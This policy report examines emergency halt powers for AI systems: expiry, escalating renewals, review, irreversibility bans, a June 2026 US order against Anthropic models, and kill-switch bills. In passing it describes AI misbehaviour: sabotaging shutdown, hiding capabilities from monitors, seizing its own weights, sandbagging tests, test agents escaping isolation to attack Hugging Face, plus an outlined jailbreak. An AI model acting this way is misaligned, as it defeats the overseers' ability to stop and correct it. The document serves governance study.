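# Emergency halts for AI systems: automatic expiry, rising renewal thresholds and bans on irreversible actions

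## What an emergency halt is and why it needs limits

An emergency halt is an order to stop an AI system before anyone has established exactly what is wrong with it. A government official, the company that runs the system or an intergovernmental body may have the power to order one. The argument for this power is that AI systems can do damage faster than investigators can explain it. But governments have often kept emergency powers long after the danger that justified them had passed, so there is also a case for limits. This report covers four limits: orders that expire automatically, renewals that need more votes each time, compulsory review of repeated renewals, and a ban on irreversible actions during the emergency.

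### Stopping an AI system

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to manage its stock. An agent is an AI system that acts through other software, rather than only producing text as a simple chatbot does. This one reads sales figures, places orders with suppliers and updates the records the warehouse uses to check what the firm owns and owes. One night it starts ordering a hundred times too much of everything and alters the records to match.

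Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, separates the model from the program around it. The model only requests an order, and ordinary software, which holds the passwords and digital keys, places it. The wholesaler can therefore stop the agent without touching the model, by revoking the agent's keys or closing its account with the supplier. The company that hosts the model can also refuse to run it. None of these steps undoes what has already happened. Orders that the agent scheduled for tomorrow may still be in another firm's system, and the records are still wrong. Perez argues that a clean stop has to close off the scheduled tasks and the instructions already sent, one by one, and that a stop at one point can leave the activity running somewhere else.

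A *halt order* is a binding instruction to stop, suspend or restrict an AI system in an emergency, and its *trigger* is the event or finding that permits someone to issue it. The order can impose *graduated measures*, which are steps short of full shutdown, such as slowing a system or disabling one capability. For example, the wholesaler's agent might be barred from buying but still allowed to read. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce output), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It also lists milder steps for the regulator to consider, including throttling and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

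A halt also does not have to destroy anything. *Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. A halted system can run again as long as a copy of its weights exists. The House bill would require a company under a halt order to preserve the weights.

### How a halt differs from enforcement, recalls and pauses

The clearest example from outside AI is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. In March 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American operators from flying the aircraft, with immediate effect. It had preliminary evidence but had not found the cause. Perez calls this a pure example of an emergency halt. It counts as one because the regulator stopped the aircraft first and learned why they crashed afterwards.

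In ordinary enforcement, by contrast, an agency investigates and finds a violation before it imposes a remedy, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' pictures. Because the agency has already established the facts, the remedy can be permanent. A recall corrects an identified defect, often while people keep using the product. Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars over their Autosteer feature was a software update, and the cars stayed on the road.

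A planned pause in development mostly concerns systems that do not exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need for a coordinated worldwide halt, from tracking chips to inspecting data centres, and covers emergency shutdown in a separate appendix. A pause also differs politically from an emergency shutdown, since governments can negotiate a pause for years. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies publicly asked for an international capacity to slow development. Perez points out that such proposals do not settle who may stop a system that is already running.

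The boundaries can fail over time, though. A halt that lasts three years has the effect of a ban, but nobody has had to produce the proof a ban ordinarily needs.

### The two errors

A halt can be needless or last too long (*over-halting*), or it can come too late or end too soon (*under-halting*). Almost any rule that makes one of these errors rarer makes the other more likely.

Perez finds the same trade-off in escalator stop buttons, since a conspicuous button speeds up both rescues and pranks. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him. In AI policy, this problem is called the "evidence dilemma". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with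 over a hundred other experts, that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

A small chance of a very large harm can justify an emergency halt indefinitely, unless someone is working to find out whether the chance is real. Suppose a halt costs $1 million a day and the feared accident would cost $1 billion. The halt is then worth its cost whenever the chance of the accident is above one in a thousand per day. Officials cannot measure a probability that small on the first night, so they will have to act on weak evidence, and they will often be right to. But if nobody has learned anything by day 300, the same calculation still justifies the halt.

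It is hard to tell whether failing to halt a system or halting one needlessly is more common. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. That looks like a lot of under-halting, but a database of harms is unlikely to reveal needless halts because it doesn't record the work a halted system would have done. The most prominent candidate for an over-halt is the US government's order of June 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all users. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order.

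### Where the term "circuit breaker" comes from

Writers on AI halts often borrow the term "circuit breaker" from electrical engineering, where it means a preset switch that shuts off activity that exceeds a system's design capacity. Moser (1990), in *Circuit breakers*, describes the engineer as choosing in advance between temporarily losing use of the system and running a higher risk of permanent damage to it.

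Stock exchanges took up the idea after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Justia's *Circuit Breakers*, a glossary entry from the US futures regulator, traces the first known use of the term for markets to a presidential task force's report of January 1988. According to the *Working Group Staff Report on Circuit Breakers*, the purpose was to replace the improvised, destabilising halts that occur when buyers run out with orderly, pre-planned ones. Lawyers have since applied the term to AI. The National Law Review's *AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (2025) describes contract clauses that let a customer interrupt an AI system, for instance when its error rate passes an agreed level, and that set terms for restarting it.

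The comparison with trading halts is sound in part. In both cases, it is better to settle the rules before a crisis than during it. Moser also observes that closing one market pushes trading into the markets that remain open. Similarly, a halt on one AI model may well push its users towards other models, which are not necessarily safer.

Unlike a fuse, officials may gain from keeping a halt in place and may be blamed for lifting it. They also have discretion over when to impose one, whereas a breaker trips at a set level. The people who set that level can have political interests too. On Moser's account, American futures exchanges adopted price limits largely to fend off government regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *'Circuit Breaker' Proposed to Limit Markets' Volatility* reported that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, hoped a market breaker would never trip. Ackerman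 (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, takes seriously the opposite expectation about governments, that officials given emergency machinery will use it for middling crises.

The other difference is that a market panic may fade within hours of trading being stopped, while a faulty AI model has the same weights after a month's halt as it had on the first night. A household breaker trips again at once if someone resets it before repairing the short circuit, but an AI system restarted with its fault intact may do considerable harm before anyone notices.

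### Why emergency powers outlast emergencies

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including a banking emergency from 1933, according to Becky Little of History.com. Congress responded with a law that requires the president to renew each emergency every year. But the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force, and was last renewed in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* attributes such cases to the design of constitutions, which set detailed rules for who may declare an emergency and far fewer for how it must end. France declared a twelve-day emergency in 2015 and renewed it for two years. When it was about to lapse, parliament wrote several of its powers into ordinary law.

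One reason is that whoever holds a power gains from keeping it. The economist Robert Higgs compared the growth of government in crises to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction, and Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* applies his theory to the coronavirus pandemic. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency over the virus. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) tested whether the severity of the epidemic explained these declarations better than the ease of declaring and the extra powers on offer, and concluded that political self-interest largely explained them. *Emergencies*, a study of natural disasters in 122 countries by the same two economists, found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. These are correlations, and they concern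 why governments declare emergencies and how they use them more than how long the emergencies last. Still, they make it hard to assume that governments hold such powers only for the public's benefit. With AI, the gain could be leverage. An official who can keep a profitable model switched off can ask its owner for concessions, and in an international body, a state whose own companies lag behind may see little reason to let the leader restart quickly.

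Fear of blame also gives officials a reason to extend a halt. If an official lifts it and the system does harm the next week, everyone will know whose decision it was. The losses from an extension are spread over thousands of users, few of whom will ever know what they missed. Ackerman, writing about terrorism, expects politicians eager to calm a frightened public to do lasting damage to civil liberties for a similar reason.

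The incentive reverses when the company holds the power to halt its own system. It loses revenue every day that the system is off, so it is more likely to stop too late and restart too early. A large company can also sue and lobby against a government's halt in ways that the detainees in Ackerman's examples mostly cannot. Halts on AI systems may therefore be shorter than the historical record suggests.

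Finally, the relevant information is divided among a few parties. The developer has the weights and test results, the business that deployed the agent knows which records it touched, and a government may have intelligence that it will not share. Perez finds no legal way to combine this information, and adds that a capable system may corrupt the evidence. The halt adds to the problem because a system that is off produces no new operating records. Unless the order requires tests, the ignorance that justified the halt will still be there a year later.

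A long emergency is not necessarily an abuse, because some dangers last. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) criticise the view that constitutional rules should bind as strictly in an emergency as at any other time, and a limit that treated every long halt as an abuse would deserve similar criticism. A limit can reasonably require someone to show that the danger is still there.

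### The four limits

*Automatic expiry* is a rule that an order ends on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. It reduces over-halting because a halt no longer continues just because nobody acts to end it. Rome's dictators held office for six months with no renewal, and Ackerman reports that none of about ninety overstayed, though he doubts that the model suits modern states. Automatic expiry also risks under-halting. The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date, and the aircraft returned to service after twenty months on proof of repair. A six-month limit might have returned it to service with the fault unrepaired. The effect of expiry depends on the *default on expiry*, which is whether the system restarts or stays off if nobody renews the order, and on the *restart conditions*, which are the evidence or repairs that the operator must supply before a halted system may run again.

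A *renewal* extends an order for a further fixed period. Under an *escalating threshold*, which Ackerman proposed for states of emergency, each renewal needs a larger share of votes, or more senior approval, than the last. This too helps prevent halts that last too long, because a bare majority cannot keep renewing one forever. But it also gives power to a minority: if the fourth renewal needs 80 votes out of 100, 21 members can end a halt that the other 79 think necessary. It also gives officials a motive for *re-issue*, which is replacing an expiring order with a new one on the same facts so that the sequence of renewals starts again.

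Under compulsory review, someone who did not issue the order examines the evidence after a certain number of renewals. Of the four limits, this one is the most likely to reduce both errors, because a reviewer who sees the test results may catch a halt that no longer has a basis or a restart that comes too early. A reviewer with poor access to the facts may make mistakes in either direction. Review can also become a formality that makes a bad halt look more legitimate. France's highest administrative court affirmed the strictest scrutiny for emergency measures, but Johnson cites an analysis in which nearly half of the measures often received less.

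While an emergency order is in force, an *irreversibility ban* forbids acts that cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a model's weights. The ban keeps mistaken halts correctable, though it does not make them rarer. If the wholesaler's agent turns out to have had a trivial fault, the wholesaler can have it back. The drawback is under-halting when only a permanent act would remove the danger. If thieves are about to copy the weights of a model that can help people build weapons, the ban rules out deleting them, even though deletion may be the one sure protection.

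## Taking stock of the halt powers that exist for AI

None of these four limits applied when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026. The government acted under export-control law, which Congress wrote for goods and technology leaving the country, and it set no date for the restriction to end. The models were back online nineteen days later.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and block the dangerous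 ones. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Accounts differ on how long they gave it. An Anthropic source told Axios that in a 1 p.m. call officials gave the company ninety minutes and no details of the threat. Politico, as relayed by Digital Today, reported that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours. In both accounts, Anthropic did not comply.

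A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, with no exception for Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The order was written as a graduated measure that let Americans keep their access, but it led to a full shutdown, which Lutnick may have wanted. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the company couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick answered that this was the point.

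The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so if a narrow one justified a recall, every company would have to stop releasing models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in statute.

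Most of the public technical evidence favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, described its method in remarks that thezvi quotes. The researchers gave the models code containing known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then manually turned the fixes into scripts that tested the patches. Anthropic later found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in the report. But it was Anthropic that gave Moussouris the report, and the government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

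An official could still defend the order by arguing that a trick that gets past the safeguards to something harmless might also get past them to something dangerous. On 12 June, nobody outside Anthropic could be sure that it wouldn't. thezvi, who thinks the order was a mistake, proposes testing this with a flaw in real, unpatched software that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models cannot, to see whether the same trick gets Fable 5 to exploit it. Lutnick's letter did not call for such a test.

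The models came back in stages. Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which released Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's foreign employees but kept the controls on Fable 5. Until then the order had barred those employees from using the models while the company was trying to repair the safeguards, a problem Rozenshtein had warned of in the first days. Anthropic meanwhile trained a classifier that, by the company's figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick announced the withdrawal of the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

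### What the order left out

Bloomberg published the order on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The government never published it. The letter that Bloomberg obtained cites two provisions as its legal basis, although Perez describes the basis as unstated. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

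Lawyers doubted that either provision stretched this far. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export, because the customer never receives the software. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 likewise receives an answer but not the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The military-intelligence rule also applies only to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a huge number of Claude's answers, so access eventually gives away the technology. An essay in Harvard Law Review considers this argument and finds it a stretch under the existing rules. Rozenshtein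 thought the authority was at least plausible.

The order also seemed inconsistent with the administration's stated policy. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order on advanced AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* notes. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials nevertheless complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order.

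The licence requirement had no end date and applied "until further notice", according to the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). But one official told reporters that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic could not have met that condition through its own repairs.

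The order had no end date, so nobody had to decide whether to renew it. No other department had to approve it either. Kessler told the House committee that letters of this type, unlike licence decisions, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Courts offered little help in the time available. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The export-control statute also exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review.

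The letter explained how to apply for a licence but did not say what repairs would be enough for a restart. Anthropic and the department worked that out in private talks. In his second letter, Lutnick credited the company with a commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By 30 June Anthropic had also promised early access to future models, computing power for government testing and staff for joint research. These promises have little to do with the safeguard that Amazon's researchers got past. Anthropic presents them partly as a continuation of earlier work and partly as its own proposals, so they may not have been required for a restart, but outsiders cannot tell because the order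 set no restart conditions.

The halt was short even without an expiry rule, because both sides wanted it to end. The government was concerned that a long ban might shake confidence in the American AI industry, as Rozenshtein observed at the time. A smaller company, with fewer customers to complain on its behalf, might have waited longer.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has been before the U.S. House of Representatives since 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security halt AI systems, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

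The U.S. House of Representatives text of 13 July covers a company if it offers an AI system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The Secretary would update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. The bill seems to exclude a company that only publishes its model's weights for download or keeps the model for its own use, even if the model is dangerous.

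The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
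- the developer or operator loses control, for instance because the system changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights without permission.

By this list, the bill would probably not have authorised the order against Anthropic. In a jailbreak, people misuse a model, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses.

The list also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, and 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Perez recounts. OpenAI could argue that the attack was part of a test. The government could answer that the bill describes testing as something done in a controlled environment, and that this test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the open internet, though one added sentence in the bill could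 settle the question.

After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary can order any action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the weights and its operating records, tell its users and operators how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary checks compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress, though the bill gives no deadline for the report.

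A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, the same official who issued the order, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to reply, and no reply counts as a refusal, so the company has an answer within seven days of the order. This default is the reverse of automatic expiry, because the halt continues if the Secretary does nothing. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order if it files within 60 days, and together these options still give it much more recourse than Anthropic had in June.

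The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day, after a hearing, for defying an order, and up to $2 million for other violations. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the larger fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15% of a day's revenue, and the company might be tempted to pay rather than comply. The Attorney General could then go to court to enforce the order.

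The text sets no end date for an order, no renewal vote and no conditions for restarting. It also does not require the Secretary to review an order again after the first week. A company could argue on day 100 that a shutdown was no longer proportionate because the danger had passed, but its 48 hours to petition and 60 days to sue would have run out. It would then depend on the Secretary's willingness to listen.

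### Congress and California

Congress has not enacted the bill or any other law on stopping AI systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that Congress had three AI bills pending and no timetable for a vote on any of them.

The Senate came closest to acting on 16 September, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. He objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch in every advanced model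 sold in the United States, but it would let the company decide when to use it and give the government no power to order a halt.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. In September 2026 he signed an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to reconsider the idea, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports. The order did not itself require developers to be able to shut down their models.

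Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have independently verified shutdown plans for their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use the power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which would give officials information they could act on during an emergency.

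These are proposals, and legislators can introduce bills only when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign one. When Newsom announced the plan, he did not say how long a shutdown order could last or who would review it, so the legislature can still add those limits.

### Powers outside the United States

The European Union has the strongest power in force over general-purpose models, the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the Union, the Commission can also require measures to reduce that risk. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider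 offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 suits a regulator that has weeks to act better than one that has ninety minutes. It sets no maximum length for a restriction and does not say what a provider must show to get a withdrawn model back on sale. National authorities have a separate procedure for individual AI systems that present a risk. They can restrict a system provisionally if the operator does not correct it in time. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the law treats the restriction as justified, so the halt stays in place when officials do not object, as under H.R. 9917.

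The Act's best-known stopping rule requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state, as Perez notes. The rule doesn't give anyone outside the company the authority to press the button.

South Korea comes closer to a true emergency power. Its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of a central government agency ask a provider for an emergency shutdown to prevent urgent harm to life or limb, and the provider must comply unless it has a justifiable reason to refuse. The power does not cover purely economic damage, however large. A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation. The fine for ignoring that order is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), a small sum for a large developer.

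Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must urgently fix, suspend or withdraw the system and must notify the authorities, who can themselves require a suspension, a withdrawal or a new assessment. The company therefore has the first duty to stop the system, with the state as a backstop, much as California's panel proposes.

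In China, the 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing and transmitting it. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. This power is closer to ordinary enforcement than to an emergency halt, because it depends on a breach of the rules. In an emergency that seriously threatens public security, the Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a given area with the State Council's approval, which would affect much more than AI.

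### How much of this adds up to a law of stopping

Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of them fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when the system may run again. The survey counts an EU regulation and an American state's disclosure law equally, so it is hard to tell how much of the world's AI the seven cover. The missing rules on restarting are more telling, because Lutnick's letter and H.R. 9917 lack them too.

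Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of whether the lack of such powers matters. It found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of cases. The incidents date from 2003 to 2026 and come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Perez set aside 80 of them to develop a coding scheme. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the rest. They first screened out cases where AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. For each, they recorded what had stopped the system: a technical cutoff, a company's decision, an intervention by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, a government order, or nothing.

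Where nothing had stopped the system, the coding also recorded whether a stop had been feasible and what was missing. The problem was more often that nobody could stop the system, because the technology or the legal authority did not exist, than that someone had failed to use an existing power. Perez found that the gap was mostly in law or institutions when the harm was to information, finances or society at large. When the harm was physical, or the system was an agent, the technology was more often missing. This matters to anyone drafting a halt power for agents, because an order to stop is useless if nobody can carry it out.

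These results should be treated as rough for several reasons. News reports are often written soon after the event, so they may omit that a company quietly withdrew its product a month later. Two language models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. Perez settled the hard cases personally, under rules fixed before the final resolution but after a look at the disagreements in 200 incidents. The finding about agents rests on few cases because agentic incidents were rare in the database, and the category includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, which have little in common with the wholesaler's purchasing agent.

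### Halts that companies imposed on themselves

Companies also held back or stopped AI systems in 2026 without any binding order. From April, Anthropic gave its Mythos models only to selected partners, about fifty organisations at first, because of what attackers could do with them. Restricting a model before general release is easier for a company than withdrawing a product that people already depend on. After Fable 5 was released, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw it, and the company refused until it received a formal order.

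OpenAI yielded to a similar request. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and described this as a short-term step. It made the models generally available on 9 July. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest and that the government's only formal leverage was a set of voluntary testing agreements. But the request came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI is unlikely to have felt free to refuse. A halt of this kind leaves even less of a record than Lutnick's letter, because there is no order for a court to review or anyone to renew.

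The company affected by an AI system can sometimes stop it too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it out without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own machines but could not switch off agents running on someone else's.

Since June, Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic says the draft would score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. For the most severe class, Anthropic proposes to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. That would give the company a trigger agreed in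 advance, which both sides lacked on 12 June. But the proposal does not commit Anthropic to taking a model offline, and the company would do the scoring itself.

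## Deciding who may start a halt, on what signal, and what it stops

One cabinet secretary issued the June 2026 order in a single letter, and the two sides had never agreed on what evidence would justify it. Anyone drafting a better procedure has to decide who may start a halt, what signal they need, and how much of the system the order stops. The usual approach is to let a halt start easily and make it harder to extend.

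### Easy to start, hard to continue

The people who first notice a danger are often junior, and they may have only minutes to act. If they are wrong, stopping the system for an hour usually does little harm. Stopping it for a month does far more, and by then there has been time to check the evidence. It therefore makes sense to require little proof to start a halt and more to extend it.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, applies this bargain to an imagined US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by contacting one designated colleague, who would stop it. This colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it. The person who called the halt might have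 an hour to justify it in writing, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. One precedent is Toyota, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord that stops it.

A spy or disgruntled employee could delay the project by starting a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which a compliance team would review quickly, but a model might escape control during the review. Requiring senior approval to extend a halt beyond an hour limits the delay a saboteur can cause with one halt, though someone would also have to watch for an employee who starts one every day.

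The bargain works only if short halts do little harm. Developers can normally resume a halted training run from a saved copy. But if hospitals use a model to sort emergency patients, some might die if it is unavailable for an hour, so halting a system like that should require more evidence or more authority at the start. Perez shows that American safety law includes both halts that an agency can order itself and halts that need a court. The environmental regulator can issue a temporary order itself when there is no time to sue, but a workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first ask a court.

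### A rule, an official or a panel

An automatic rule is the fastest way to start a halt. In a chemical plant, sensors trigger the shutdown valves as soon as a reading crosses a limit, so the shutdown doesn't depend on someone having the courage to order it. People often fail to stop when they should. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to a figure Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time.

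The number of false alarms from an automatic rule depends on where its designers set the limit. The rule is hard to abuse during an emergency, but someone can tamper with it beforehand. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram its safety controllers, but only because the malware had accidentally shut the plant down. A capable AI model could also distort the readings itself, for instance by deliberately failing a test of its abilities. Accountability is weak too, because the people who chose the limit may have left years before it triggers a halt.

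An automatic rule also needs something to measure. In one experiment that Perez describes, a monitor detected about 95% of AI agents' violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. A rule could use a monitor like that to suspend a single agent. But one of the triggers in H.R. 9917 is a model concealing an intention, which no simple sensor can detect, so a person has to judge whether it has happened.

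A single official can order a halt within hours, using evidence that nobody foresaw. But the power to act alone does not guarantee speed. The Federal Aviation Administration needed no court's permission to ground the 737 MAX, yet it acted two days after China and a day after the European regulator. One official can also act on a mistake or a grudge with nobody to object, or threaten a halt to extract concessions without issuing one. The advantage is that it is clear who is responsible, provided that the official has to sign the order and give reasons.

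A panel is slower, because its members have to meet and agree. It will probably start fewer needless halts, since one alarmed or hostile member cannot act alone. But it is more likely to miss a real emergency, and when a vote turns out badly each member can blame the others. A panel is better suited to deciding when to restart a system than when to halt it, because the system stays off while the panel deliberates, so a slow decision delays the work but does not expose anyone to the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the restart decision to a board of technical experts, to whom the developers must present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe to run.

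A halt power can combine all of these. An automatic rule might suspend one agent for minutes, an official might halt a whole system for days, and a longer halt might need a panel's approval.

The law can also let many more people raise an alarm than start a halt. On current British trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. This limits the harm from misuse, which is common. One train company counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018. But someone has to respond to alarms quickly. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. A researcher who reports a dangerous model to a regulator should likewise get a quick reply, or they may try something riskier, such as publishing the flaw.

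Whoever starts a halt also has to prove who they are. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Automatic halts in stock markets

Stock markets have used automatic halts for decades. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts apply only until 3:25 p.m.

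The early limits were tighter. On 27 October 1997, a 4.54% fall in the Dow Jones index stopped trading for half an hour, according to a 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang. When trading resumed, prices fell to the next limit within 24 minutes, and the market closed early. It steadied the next day, and regulators later widened the limits considerably.

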